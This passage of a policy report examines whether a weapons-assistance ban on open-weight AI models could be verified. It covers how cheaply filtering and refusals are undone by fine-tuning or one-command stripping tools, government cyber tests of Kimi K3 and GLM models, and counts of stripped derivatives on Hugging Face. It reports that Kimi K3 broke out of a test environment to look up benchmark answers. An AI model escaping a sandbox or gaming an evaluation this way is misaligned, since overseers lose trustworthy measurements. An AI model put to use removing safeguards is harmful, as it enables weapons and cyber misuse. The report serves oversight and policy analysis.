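The disagreement is partly about wording. O'Brien and colleagues called their safeguard tamper-resistant because it withstood an attack far longer than earlier defences had. Maiwald and colleagues called theirs "not durable" because an attacker could undo it on a modest budget. Both attacks cost less than $100, but O'Brien's team compared filtering with other defences, while Maiwald's compared it with an attacker's means, which is the relevant comparison for a weapons ban.

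Casper and colleagues also read the evidence as showing that filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a niche within one. The Evo 2 results fit this, since a missing species was easy to relearn from its close relatives, while a missing genus was much harder. But broadening the filter has diminishing returns. In Maiwald and colleagues' models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times the damage. A broader filter also removes more data that honest users want, including material for vaccine research.

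The type of model probably matters too. Viral sequences are available in well-organized public databases, and a DNA model can learn from them directly. The text needed to train a language model about weapons is scattered, and some of the important knowledge may never have been written down. An attacker on a language model might therefore spend more on finding data than on computing, and the cost of finding data is not included in any of these experiments.

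Implementation is harder to assess because developers rarely publish how much they filtered. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss matched the company's closed o4-mini on biology tests despite having half as much biology-related training data. Filtering also does little to change a model's behaviour, as opposed to its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to explain a hazardous procedure, whereas it can learn to be toxic or obey harmful requests from almost anywhere in its training data.

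Cyber ability is harder to filter out than biology because a defender looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit, and both depend on general programming skill. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what makes a model good at writing and fixing code, which is the main thing many customers want. A narrower filter leaves most of the ability in place. Moonshot found this when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the model still did well on a hacking test. A state therefore shouldn't expect filtering to help much with the cyber part of a weapons-assistance ban.

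### Whether a temporary obstacle is worth having

Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it can eventually be removed. One that takes $100 and a weekend to undo will stop some people who would have misused a model on impulse. Filtering training data adds less than 1 percent to the computing cost, so even a modest benefit could justify it. Its clearest advantage may be that it also protects against accidents.

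The cost of undoing the filter may grow with the size of the model. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, it rose three- to sixfold between models with 650 million and 3 billion weights, a 4.6-fold increase in size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. This is a long extrapolation from small protein models, and language models may behave differently.

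The reply is much weaker against a determined attacker, though, because one person can pay to undo the safeguard and share the result. If costs halved every year, as in the earlier example, the $5,000 to $8,000 cost would fall to between $600 and $1,000 in three years. To still cost $10,000 to undo by then, a safeguard would have to cost $80,000 to undo today, about a thousand times the highest figure Maiwald and colleagues measured.

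Filtering would be more effective if the missing data were hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from the target virus family and did not readily generalize from other families. Righetti and colleagues therefore urge governments to restrict access to new datasets on dangerous pathogens and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A state could verify both measures more easily than the condition of every downloaded model, but neither would restrict access to genomes that are already public.

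### Measuring tamper resistance

A compliance statement would need to express tamper resistance as a number. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure it in several ways, including steps, tokens, computing and effort. The results above look very different depending on the measure.

| Study | Model | What the attack achieved | Amount of fine-tuning | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
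| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | Limited recovery of biology knowledge | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Under $100 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion | Predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 2.09 million tokens | About 2 cents |
| Wei and colleagues | DNA, 7 billion | Mutation rankings close to an unfiltered model's | 2,000 steps | About $58 |
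| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Matched an unfiltered twin on viral proteins | 12 to 20 chip-hours | $47 to $79 |
| Righetti and colleagues | DNA, 7 billion | Better predictions for the viruses it trained on | 350 steps | About $760, including the agent |

(The costs for Glarou and Jaggi and for Wei and colleagues assume $2 per chip-hour.)

Steps are the least useful measure because a step has no fixed size. Maiwald and colleagues' steps each covered about 262,000 tokens, eight times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' did. An attacker could cut the number of steps by making each one larger. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a larger model needs more computation to process each token, and the total depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Filtering alone lasted for 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test, which tracked predictions of medical text, and for hundreds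 of millions in O'Brien and colleagues' test, which used questions about hazardous biology.

A measure in dollars comes closest to what the states need to know. In the notation of the worst-case claim, a release's tamper resistance is the smallest budget *c* at which some model in *D(c)* reaches the threshold *T*. A dollar figure should be dated and should include the cost of data and labour as well as computing.

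The skill needed to undo a safeguard has no natural unit, but evaluators could measure it the way they measure uplift. They would recruit people with a stated background, give them the best available coding agent and a fixed budget, and count how many undo the safeguard within, say, a month. They would need to repeat the trial whenever agents improved noticeably.

Whatever unit is used to measure a model's resistance to tampering, further experiments can only lower the figure, as with any worst-case claim. A state could still report honestly that a $50,000 attack had failed if it named the date, the testers' skill, the attacks they tried and the data they had. It should not shorten this to "the model resists $50,000 of tampering". The state would also need tests tied to uplift, because these studies measured only predictions and quiz scores.

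## Government and independent tests at release, and capability gained afterwards

Most of the models in those experiments were small or purpose-built. A state writing a compliance statement would more naturally cite an official test of a major release. Two government bodies publish such tests: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

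### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. The agencies therefore had a week to test the model and report, which left four days for anyone to act on their findings before the weights were public.

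The evaluators apparently tested the version on Moonshot's servers, and they say its "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests. Outsiders can't confirm that the hosted model and the published file were identical. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. Anyone can repeat a test done that way, but CAISI published its results 22 days after the release, too late to influence it.

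ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Evaluators check 16 milestones per flaw and report the share the model reached. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

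The agencies also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the agencies' results with the average ExploitBench score for the top US models, 76.2 percent, from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
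|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not reported | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, and the gap is probably larger than the difference in step counts. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

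The single complete attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert someone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route to the target. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

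They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. This makes its ability scores more trustworthy, because a model that refuses can look harmless, as gpt-oss did when it scored zero on questions about biological threats. Stripping Kimi K3's refusals would probably not raise its scores much, since it already attempted the tasks. The agencies switched off the US models' usual filters, so the table compares what the models can do, which is more than the public can get from the closed ones.

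The agencies called the assessment preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses the possibility that the scores were low because Moonshot trained the model on answers from a closed model that blocks hacking requests.

### What other official and independent tests covered

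CAISI had tested Chinese open-weight models before, evaluating DeepSeek's in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year. It found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Both solved 40 percent of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench set, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. The evaluation also covered software, science, mathematics and political censorship, but not help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

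The GLM-5.2 assessment does include biology. CAISI asked several models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. However, CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A model that confidently invented a procedure would score badly on safeguards even though it gave no uplift. The result is therefore evidence of how readily the models answer, but a state enforcing a weapons-assistance ban would need evidence of whether the answers help.

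CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, though this is the cheapest derivative to make and the most predictable. It acknowledges that people can remove the refusals and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, received more outside testing. Z.AI announced it on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due to be released, and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

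Twelve days later, Anthropic's researchers published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tried. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. Still, if the figures are roughly right, Z.AI's two extra weeks did little to strengthen the safeguards.

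In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). By then, people had been able to download the model for about two months.

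### How long open models stay behind closed ones

Finding that an open model is well behind the best closed ones is reassuring only while it stays behind. Evaluators estimate the lag by identifying a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly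 shorter.

Other estimates are close to this one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on an index of several tests. Fasano and colleagues note that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. For general ability, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months.

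UK AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a preparation window. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can find them. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, a government should plan for an open model with the same ability between May and August. The open model could come sooner, because the lag is an average and capability advances in uneven jumps.

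A compliance statement can become outdated in far less than four months. On 23 July, a government could have said that the best open-weight model scored about a third on ExploitBench. On 14 August, 22 days later, Z.AI announced a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen.

That is a change in the field, and the K3 file stayed the same. A state might therefore argue that its statement about one named model was not out of date, but this argument holds only if nobody has improved that model.

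### What Moonshot made from the same base by October

On 23 October 2026, three months after the joint assessment, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computing for post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. This post-training was largely reinforcement learning, with practice tasks from hundreds of fields. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

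Moonshot gave Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro the same in-house test of exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with their normal protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained on all of Moonshot's data solved 90.5 percent, and the released version, trained after Moonshot filtered out hacking material, solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count.

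All four scores are multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks, or some multiple of 21. If it has 21, Kimi K3 solved 7, the unfiltered version 19 and the released model 17. The jump from 7 to 17 is much too large to be luck, but filtering would then have lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily happen by chance.

Other models besides Kimi K3 follow the same pattern. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and credits every gain to post-training. DeepSeek made R1-0528, its May 2025 update of R1, by doing more post-training on the base it had used in January.

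| Models sharing a base | Time between them | Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 | 4 months | Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 2 months | ExploitBench | 21% to 24% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Moonshot's exploit test | 33.3% | 81% (90.5% unfiltered) |

(CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on 8 July and, with UK AISI, at 24 percent on 23 July. Chance or small changes in the set-up could explain the difference.)

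The evaluators who tested Kimi K3 in July did nothing wrong. They measured the model after a certain amount of post-training, and more test runs would only have made that measurement more precise. To learn what the base could do by October, they would have had to carry out Moonshot's next three months of training themselves. Of the three claims, the July test concerned the release claim. K3.1 Pro is a derivative, so it matters for the worst-case claim, but only if *c* is large enough to cover the training that produced it.

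The July result also depended on the software tested. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8, but did so on a third of Moonshot's tasks. A state that reported the score of zero without naming the software would have given a false impression even of the July model.

### Who else could have made K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has not said how much computing the post-training took, but it was certainly more than a hobbyist could manage. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100 chips. A hobbyist with one such server could not load the model, let alone train it on hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot also had its own training software, task environments and experience with the model.

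Another well-funded laboratory could attempt something similar. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence allows people to modify and redistribute the model, although large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot. A company with no interest in hacking might post-train Kimi K3 heavily to make a better coding assistant, then publish the result.

Moonshot's experience suggests how this could happen. The company traced its model's growing hacking skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. Maier takes this to show that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be generous, since somebody chose to include the security tasks, but those tasks were a small part of a programme aimed at coding and office work. Z.AI trained for security skills more deliberately. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity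 Gains*, it added data and exercises that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them.

For its own release, Moonshot removed security material from both stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning can restore what it removed, though by early December the weights had been public for only a month. Evidence from other models is mixed. Researchers restored filtered biology knowledge for under $100, but OpenAI's training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss. The question matters less for Kimi K3.1 Pro than it seems, because the model already solved 81 percent of the tasks without any fine-tuning by an attacker.

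According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot does not want its open releases to raise the highest level of hacking ability that any model has reached. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else would review. That benefit is real, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge it for GLM-5.3 too.

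Moonshot's principle has a weakness as a treaty rule, though. Closed models keep improving, so any ability becomes acceptable in an open model a few months after a closed model has it. A ban with a fixed threshold *T* would eventually forbid a release that the principle allows. Governments may also act first. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment.

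### Other ways a released model gains ability

Better tools and instructions can make a model more useful to an attacker even if nobody carries out training on Moonshot's scale. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, leaving out a short prompt that Z.AI recommends lowered the scores by 5 to 10 percent. In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, a web browser accounted for a good part of the gain in biology. Software for running agents keeps improving, and older models can use the new versions.

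Users can also let the model work for longer. Baptista and Chen report that in a timed test by Z.AI, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, an increase of about 24 percent. Over the same periods, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went from 181 tasks to 247, an increase of 36 percent, so stronger models may gain more from extra time.

Running an open model for longer is cheap. UK AISI estimates that one attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of ten attempts with Opus, an attacker could make more than 700 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a weaker model, and more attempts won't help if it lacks a necessary skill. But a state that tests a model with only ten attempts learns little about what an attacker who can afford hundreds could do with it.

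Documents can supply knowledge a model lacks. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Merging two derivatives could combine their strengths, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much dangerous ability this adds.

An open model may become more dangerous after release without any action by its developer, because people can use newer, stronger closed models to help fine-tune it. A closed coding agent did most of the work when an engineer without biology training fine-tuned Evo 2. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, researchers trained open models on a closed model's harmless-looking answers about chemistry. This closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry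 tasks, and stronger closed models produced larger gains.

These gains can combine, and no one has measured their combined effect for any release. Someone could remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, give it a newer agent program and a library of papers, and run it for a week. Evaluators could test that combination today, but not with agent programs that don't exist until 2028.

### Margins, repeat tests and tests of derivatives

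States could leave room for later gains by approving a release only if it scores well below the limit, but the margin is hard to choose. CAISI compares models with a formula in which a model of ability *θ* has odds of *e*^(*θ* − *d*) of solving a task of difficulty *d*. Under this formula, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. Post-training raised Kimi K3's success rate on Moonshot's test from 33.3 percent to 90.5 percent, which multiplied its odds of success by 19, from 0.5 to 9.5.

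If the states set the limit at 50 percent on that test, a model would have to score under 5 percent at release to stay below the limit after a 19-fold increase in its odds of success. Kimi K3 would have failed by a wide margin. So would almost any open model that is good at programming, since hacking skill and coding skill grow together. Developers could not release their best models openly, and the Portuguese hospital would be left with weaker ones.

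A margin sized for a limited budget could be much smaller. OpenAI's seven-figure attempt barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, so a margin of a few points might have been enough for that model. But a stronger base model might gain more, so each base model would need its own experiment, which costs far more than the test.

A longer delay between launch and release would burden developers less. Four more weeks would have let the agencies run their full set of tests on Kimi K3, and on a stripped version of it, before the weights came out. Moonshot would have lost some of its lead over rivals. The tests would still not have covered K3.1 Pro, which was three months away.

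States could also repeat the tests after release. Computing is a minor cost. UK AISI estimates that ten attempts on the simulated network cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Skilled staff are the larger expense, because a useful repeat has to include current tools and new fine-tuning methods. Staff also have to watch for cheating. Constantin notes that, in August, Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Given how quickly K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 followed their predecessors, testing once a year would be too slow, and every three months seems more sensible.

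If GLM-5.2 crossed the threshold in its third quarterly test, the state could correct its compliance statement, warn the operators of vulnerable systems and ask hosts to stop offering the model, but it couldn't undo the release. It would have to report that it no longer met the worst-case claim, and it would have no way to meet it again. States may be reluctant to sign a treaty that requires such a report, or to test thoroughly enough to find that a model has crossed the threshold.

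Testing derivatives would catch changes that other people have actually made. Officials could start with the most popular derivatives, since CAISI already compares download counts. If each derivative cost as much to run as GLM-5.2, giving each of the top 500 ten attempts on the simulated network would cost about $230,000. A government could afford that, although biology tests and expert graders would add to the cost.

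Download counts are a poor guide to danger. Most popular derivatives are probably compressed copies and models tuned for harmless specialized tasks, while someone planning an attack may share a dangerous version with only a few people. Officials could check for the most predictable danger more cheaply by removing the safeguards from each major release themselves, testing the result on a closed system and then deleting it.

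## Counts of modified models on public hubs

Before officials could choose derivatives to test, they would need to know how many exist and who makes them. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public hub, where each model has a page, called a repository, that holds its files and a description. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,500 models on the hub on 28 February 2026. Hugging Face's public listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 in late October, an increase of about 2,200 a day.

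### How many of the models are derivatives

No one seems to have published the exact share of models on the hub that are modified versions of others, partly because the hub relies on uploaders to say which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and compared the licences of parent and child in 320,065 cases, about one for every six models. The true share is probably higher, because derivatives with no declared parent aren't counted, but it could be lower, because a merge counts once for each parent.

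Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives, with 151,448 by August 2026, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Meta's models had about 58,000, a figure inferred from the same report. Together these derivatives make up about a tenth of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face at the end of July, a total from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

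Published totals for Qwen depend heavily on which models are counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba's own figure, reported in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), was about double Hugging Face's count from the same month. The latest figure comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn review.

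| Source | Date in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March | Over 113,000 | Models derived from Qwen |
| Hugging Face | March | Over 200,000 | Every model with a Qwen tag |
| Constellation Research | August | 151,448 | Hugging Face's count of derivatives |
| Rai | August | Over 300,000 | Alibaba's statement |
| 凤凰网 | December | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face's count of derivatives |

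Alibaba may have counted tagged models, or included models on ModelScope, its own hub. Some analysts use a narrower definition. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, to leave out abandoned experiments. A compliance statement that gave a number of derivatives would have to specify how they were counted.

### What most derivatives are for

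Most derivatives are harmless, and many add no new abilities. One family that Laufer and colleagues mapped starts from an IBM language model and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those are compressed versions of it. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own.

Volunteers make most of the compressed copies of open-weight models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Qwen's developers published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of their models into a popular compressed format. Compressed copies also have defensive uses. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to study the attack code with closed models but got refusals, so they used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

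华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6 percent of the models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Wu and colleagues looked at 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to contain a real model. Only 66,909, about 7 percent, had two or more likes from users.

### The 10a Labs census of stripped models

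The fullest count of stripped models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census that the AI security firm 10a Labs published in September. It covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers found 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collecting everything that 15 known prolific makers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30 percent as false matches.

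That left 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies repackaged to run on ordinary computers, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Excluding the datasets, the remaining 12,182 are less than 0.5 percent of the models Wu and colleagues counted on the hub at almost the same time. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten stripped models, they would still make up less than 5 percent of the hub.

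There are about 2.4 copies per original on average, but they are spread very unevenly. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies from one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average fewer than two.

Most people who remove refusals from models do not repackage the results. The researchers found at least 1,055 makers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the makers also redistributed. Most makers (61 percent) published a single model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. The largest takes public requests and partly automates its process. Another converts models of every kind and handles those with refusals removed only incidentally.

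Because the supply is concentrated in a few accounts, an official could learn a lot about it by watching them. But the search method probably exaggerates the concentration somewhat, since the researchers collected the full output of 15 prolific makers and found other people's models only if a search term matched. Because other accounts hold copies, a hub also achieves less by removing an original.

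### Faster production after an automated tool

A tool published in late 2025 let users remove a model's refusals with a single command. Before then, according to 10a Labs, removing them required some knowledge of the model's internals. Makers published about 89 original models with refusals removed a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

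The tool was probably the main cause, since it accounted for about 55 percent of new originals in its first month and 54 percent in early 2026. But the other 46 percent in early 2026 was about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Production by other methods may also have grown. Or the tool may have produced some of those models too, since 21 percent of all originals show no sign of how their makers modified them.

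At these rates, about 44 percent of the originals in the census were published in its last four and a half months. If makers kept publishing 338 a month after early March, they would have added about 3,000 by December 2026. A state that relies on the published total could therefore be reporting only about half of the models now available.

### Which original models people strip

Western models account for 57 percent of the stripped models in the census and Chinese models for 38 percent. The rest come from other countries or have no identifiable origin. Meta's Llama makes up about half of the Western group, and Qwen makes up 80 percent of the Chinese one.

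Chinese models accounted for 1 percent of new repositories in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since ranged from 43 to 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes the change to availability, as Qwen had become one of the most widely used open model families, so the increase is not evidence that Chinese developers protect their models less well. On these figures, both the United States and China would have many stripped derivatives to explain if a ban held the first developer's state responsible.

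### Applications that use stripped models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. About 37 percent are general chatbots, 16 percent are cybersecurity tools, and 16 percent are document-processing programs. The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous.

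The study's definition of "malicious" is much broader than the major cyberattacks a weapons-assistance ban would cover. It includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the repositories were dedicated malware generators, and none of the listed application types concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. However, people planning such weapons would have little reason to publish their software, so its absence from GitHub is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

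New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to a second model registry that made stripped models easy to install. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of stripped models, which is available there by default. A state that wants to know which models people use can probably learn more from how easy they are to install than from the number of uploads.

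### Why other counts differ

In August 2025, Lin, Li and colleagues identified about 11,000 stripped models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime. In September, Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 stripped models on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs.

The most obvious difference is what each study counts as a model. 10a Labs' total is 3,471 without copies and merges, far smaller than the others, and 12,182 with them. The dates also matter because both earlier studies came out before the automated tool. At 89 originals a month, 10a Labs' method would have found about 1,800 by the end of August 2025. Adding copies in the same proportion gives about 6,000 repositories, still well below both of the other totals.

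Differences in search methods may explain much of the remaining gap. 10a Labs relied mainly on names and descriptions, so it could miss stripped models whose makers didn't label them as such. Lin and colleagues mapped the links between models and used a small set of known examples to train a program to recognise stripped ones. That method can find models with unremarkable names, but it can also mislabel harmless models linked to stripped ones. The 10a Labs census also leaves out models published before 2024, which the earlier studies may have included.

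None of the totals is precise. 10a Labs did not have people check GPT-5's classifications, and it did not measure how many stripped models it missed or how many harmless ones it included. It also did not search ModelScope or other Chinese hubs, a serious gap because many stripped models are based on Qwen. Private copies are missing too. But the three studies agree on the order of magnitude, so a state could safely say that thousands of stripped models are publicly available.

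### How many are capable enough to matter

None of these studies shows how many stripped models could give material help with weapons. Sokhansanj comes closest to testing the models' behavior, and found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. Dombrowski and colleagues reached 95 percent in their laboratory, but the two studies used different requests. Sokhansanj's figure also does not measure whether the models can answer correctly.

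Size is a rough indicator of a model's knowledge. In the 10a Labs census, 41 percent of entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops. The official tests that raised the most concern about hacking used far larger models, such as Kimi K3. Most stripped models are therefore probably too weak to help much with a major attack, but 10a Labs does not report what share of its entries are large.

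Downloads across the whole hub show the same pattern. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent. But these figures include every kind of model, and an organisation that downloads a large stripped model once and runs it for months would add only one download to the count.

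A fixed size limit would also become outdated, because newer small models can do things that once required larger ones. A better census would record the original release behind each stripped model and how that release scored in tests with its refusals removed. Officials could then ignore thousands of old, weak models and focus on derivatives of perhaps a few dozen capable releases.

### Declared lineage

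Such a census depends on tracing each derivative to its source, and the simplest way is to read the uploader's tags. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with the name of its parent and say whether they fine-tuned, compressed or merged it, or made an add-on file like the hospital's. Researchers can collect these tags automatically and build family trees with millions of links.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a dataset with about 3.02 million parent-child links among 1.86 million models. Because there are more links than models, some models must have several parents or the data must record some relationships more than once, so the number of links is not the number of derivatives.

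Declared lineage also depends on uploaders recording it accurately. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for 777 of its 12,360 repositories, mostly because someone had repackaged a model with a new name and no parent tag. That is a fairly small share, but researchers can detect only missing tags, so false ones might go unnoticed.

Other information also degrades as models pass from one person to the next. In Laufer and colleagues' data, descriptions of derivatives are about half as long as those of their parents, and about 30 percent contain wording that suggests software wrote them. In 15 percent of parent-child pairs, the child has a different licence, usually a more permissive one, and the change sometimes appears to conflict with the original terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, but Gemma derivatives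 that change licence most often switch to one without that condition. A clause forbidding weapons use could be lost in the same way.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. If the first modifier names the wrong parent model, the error carries over to every later model that relies on that label.

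### Comparing the weights

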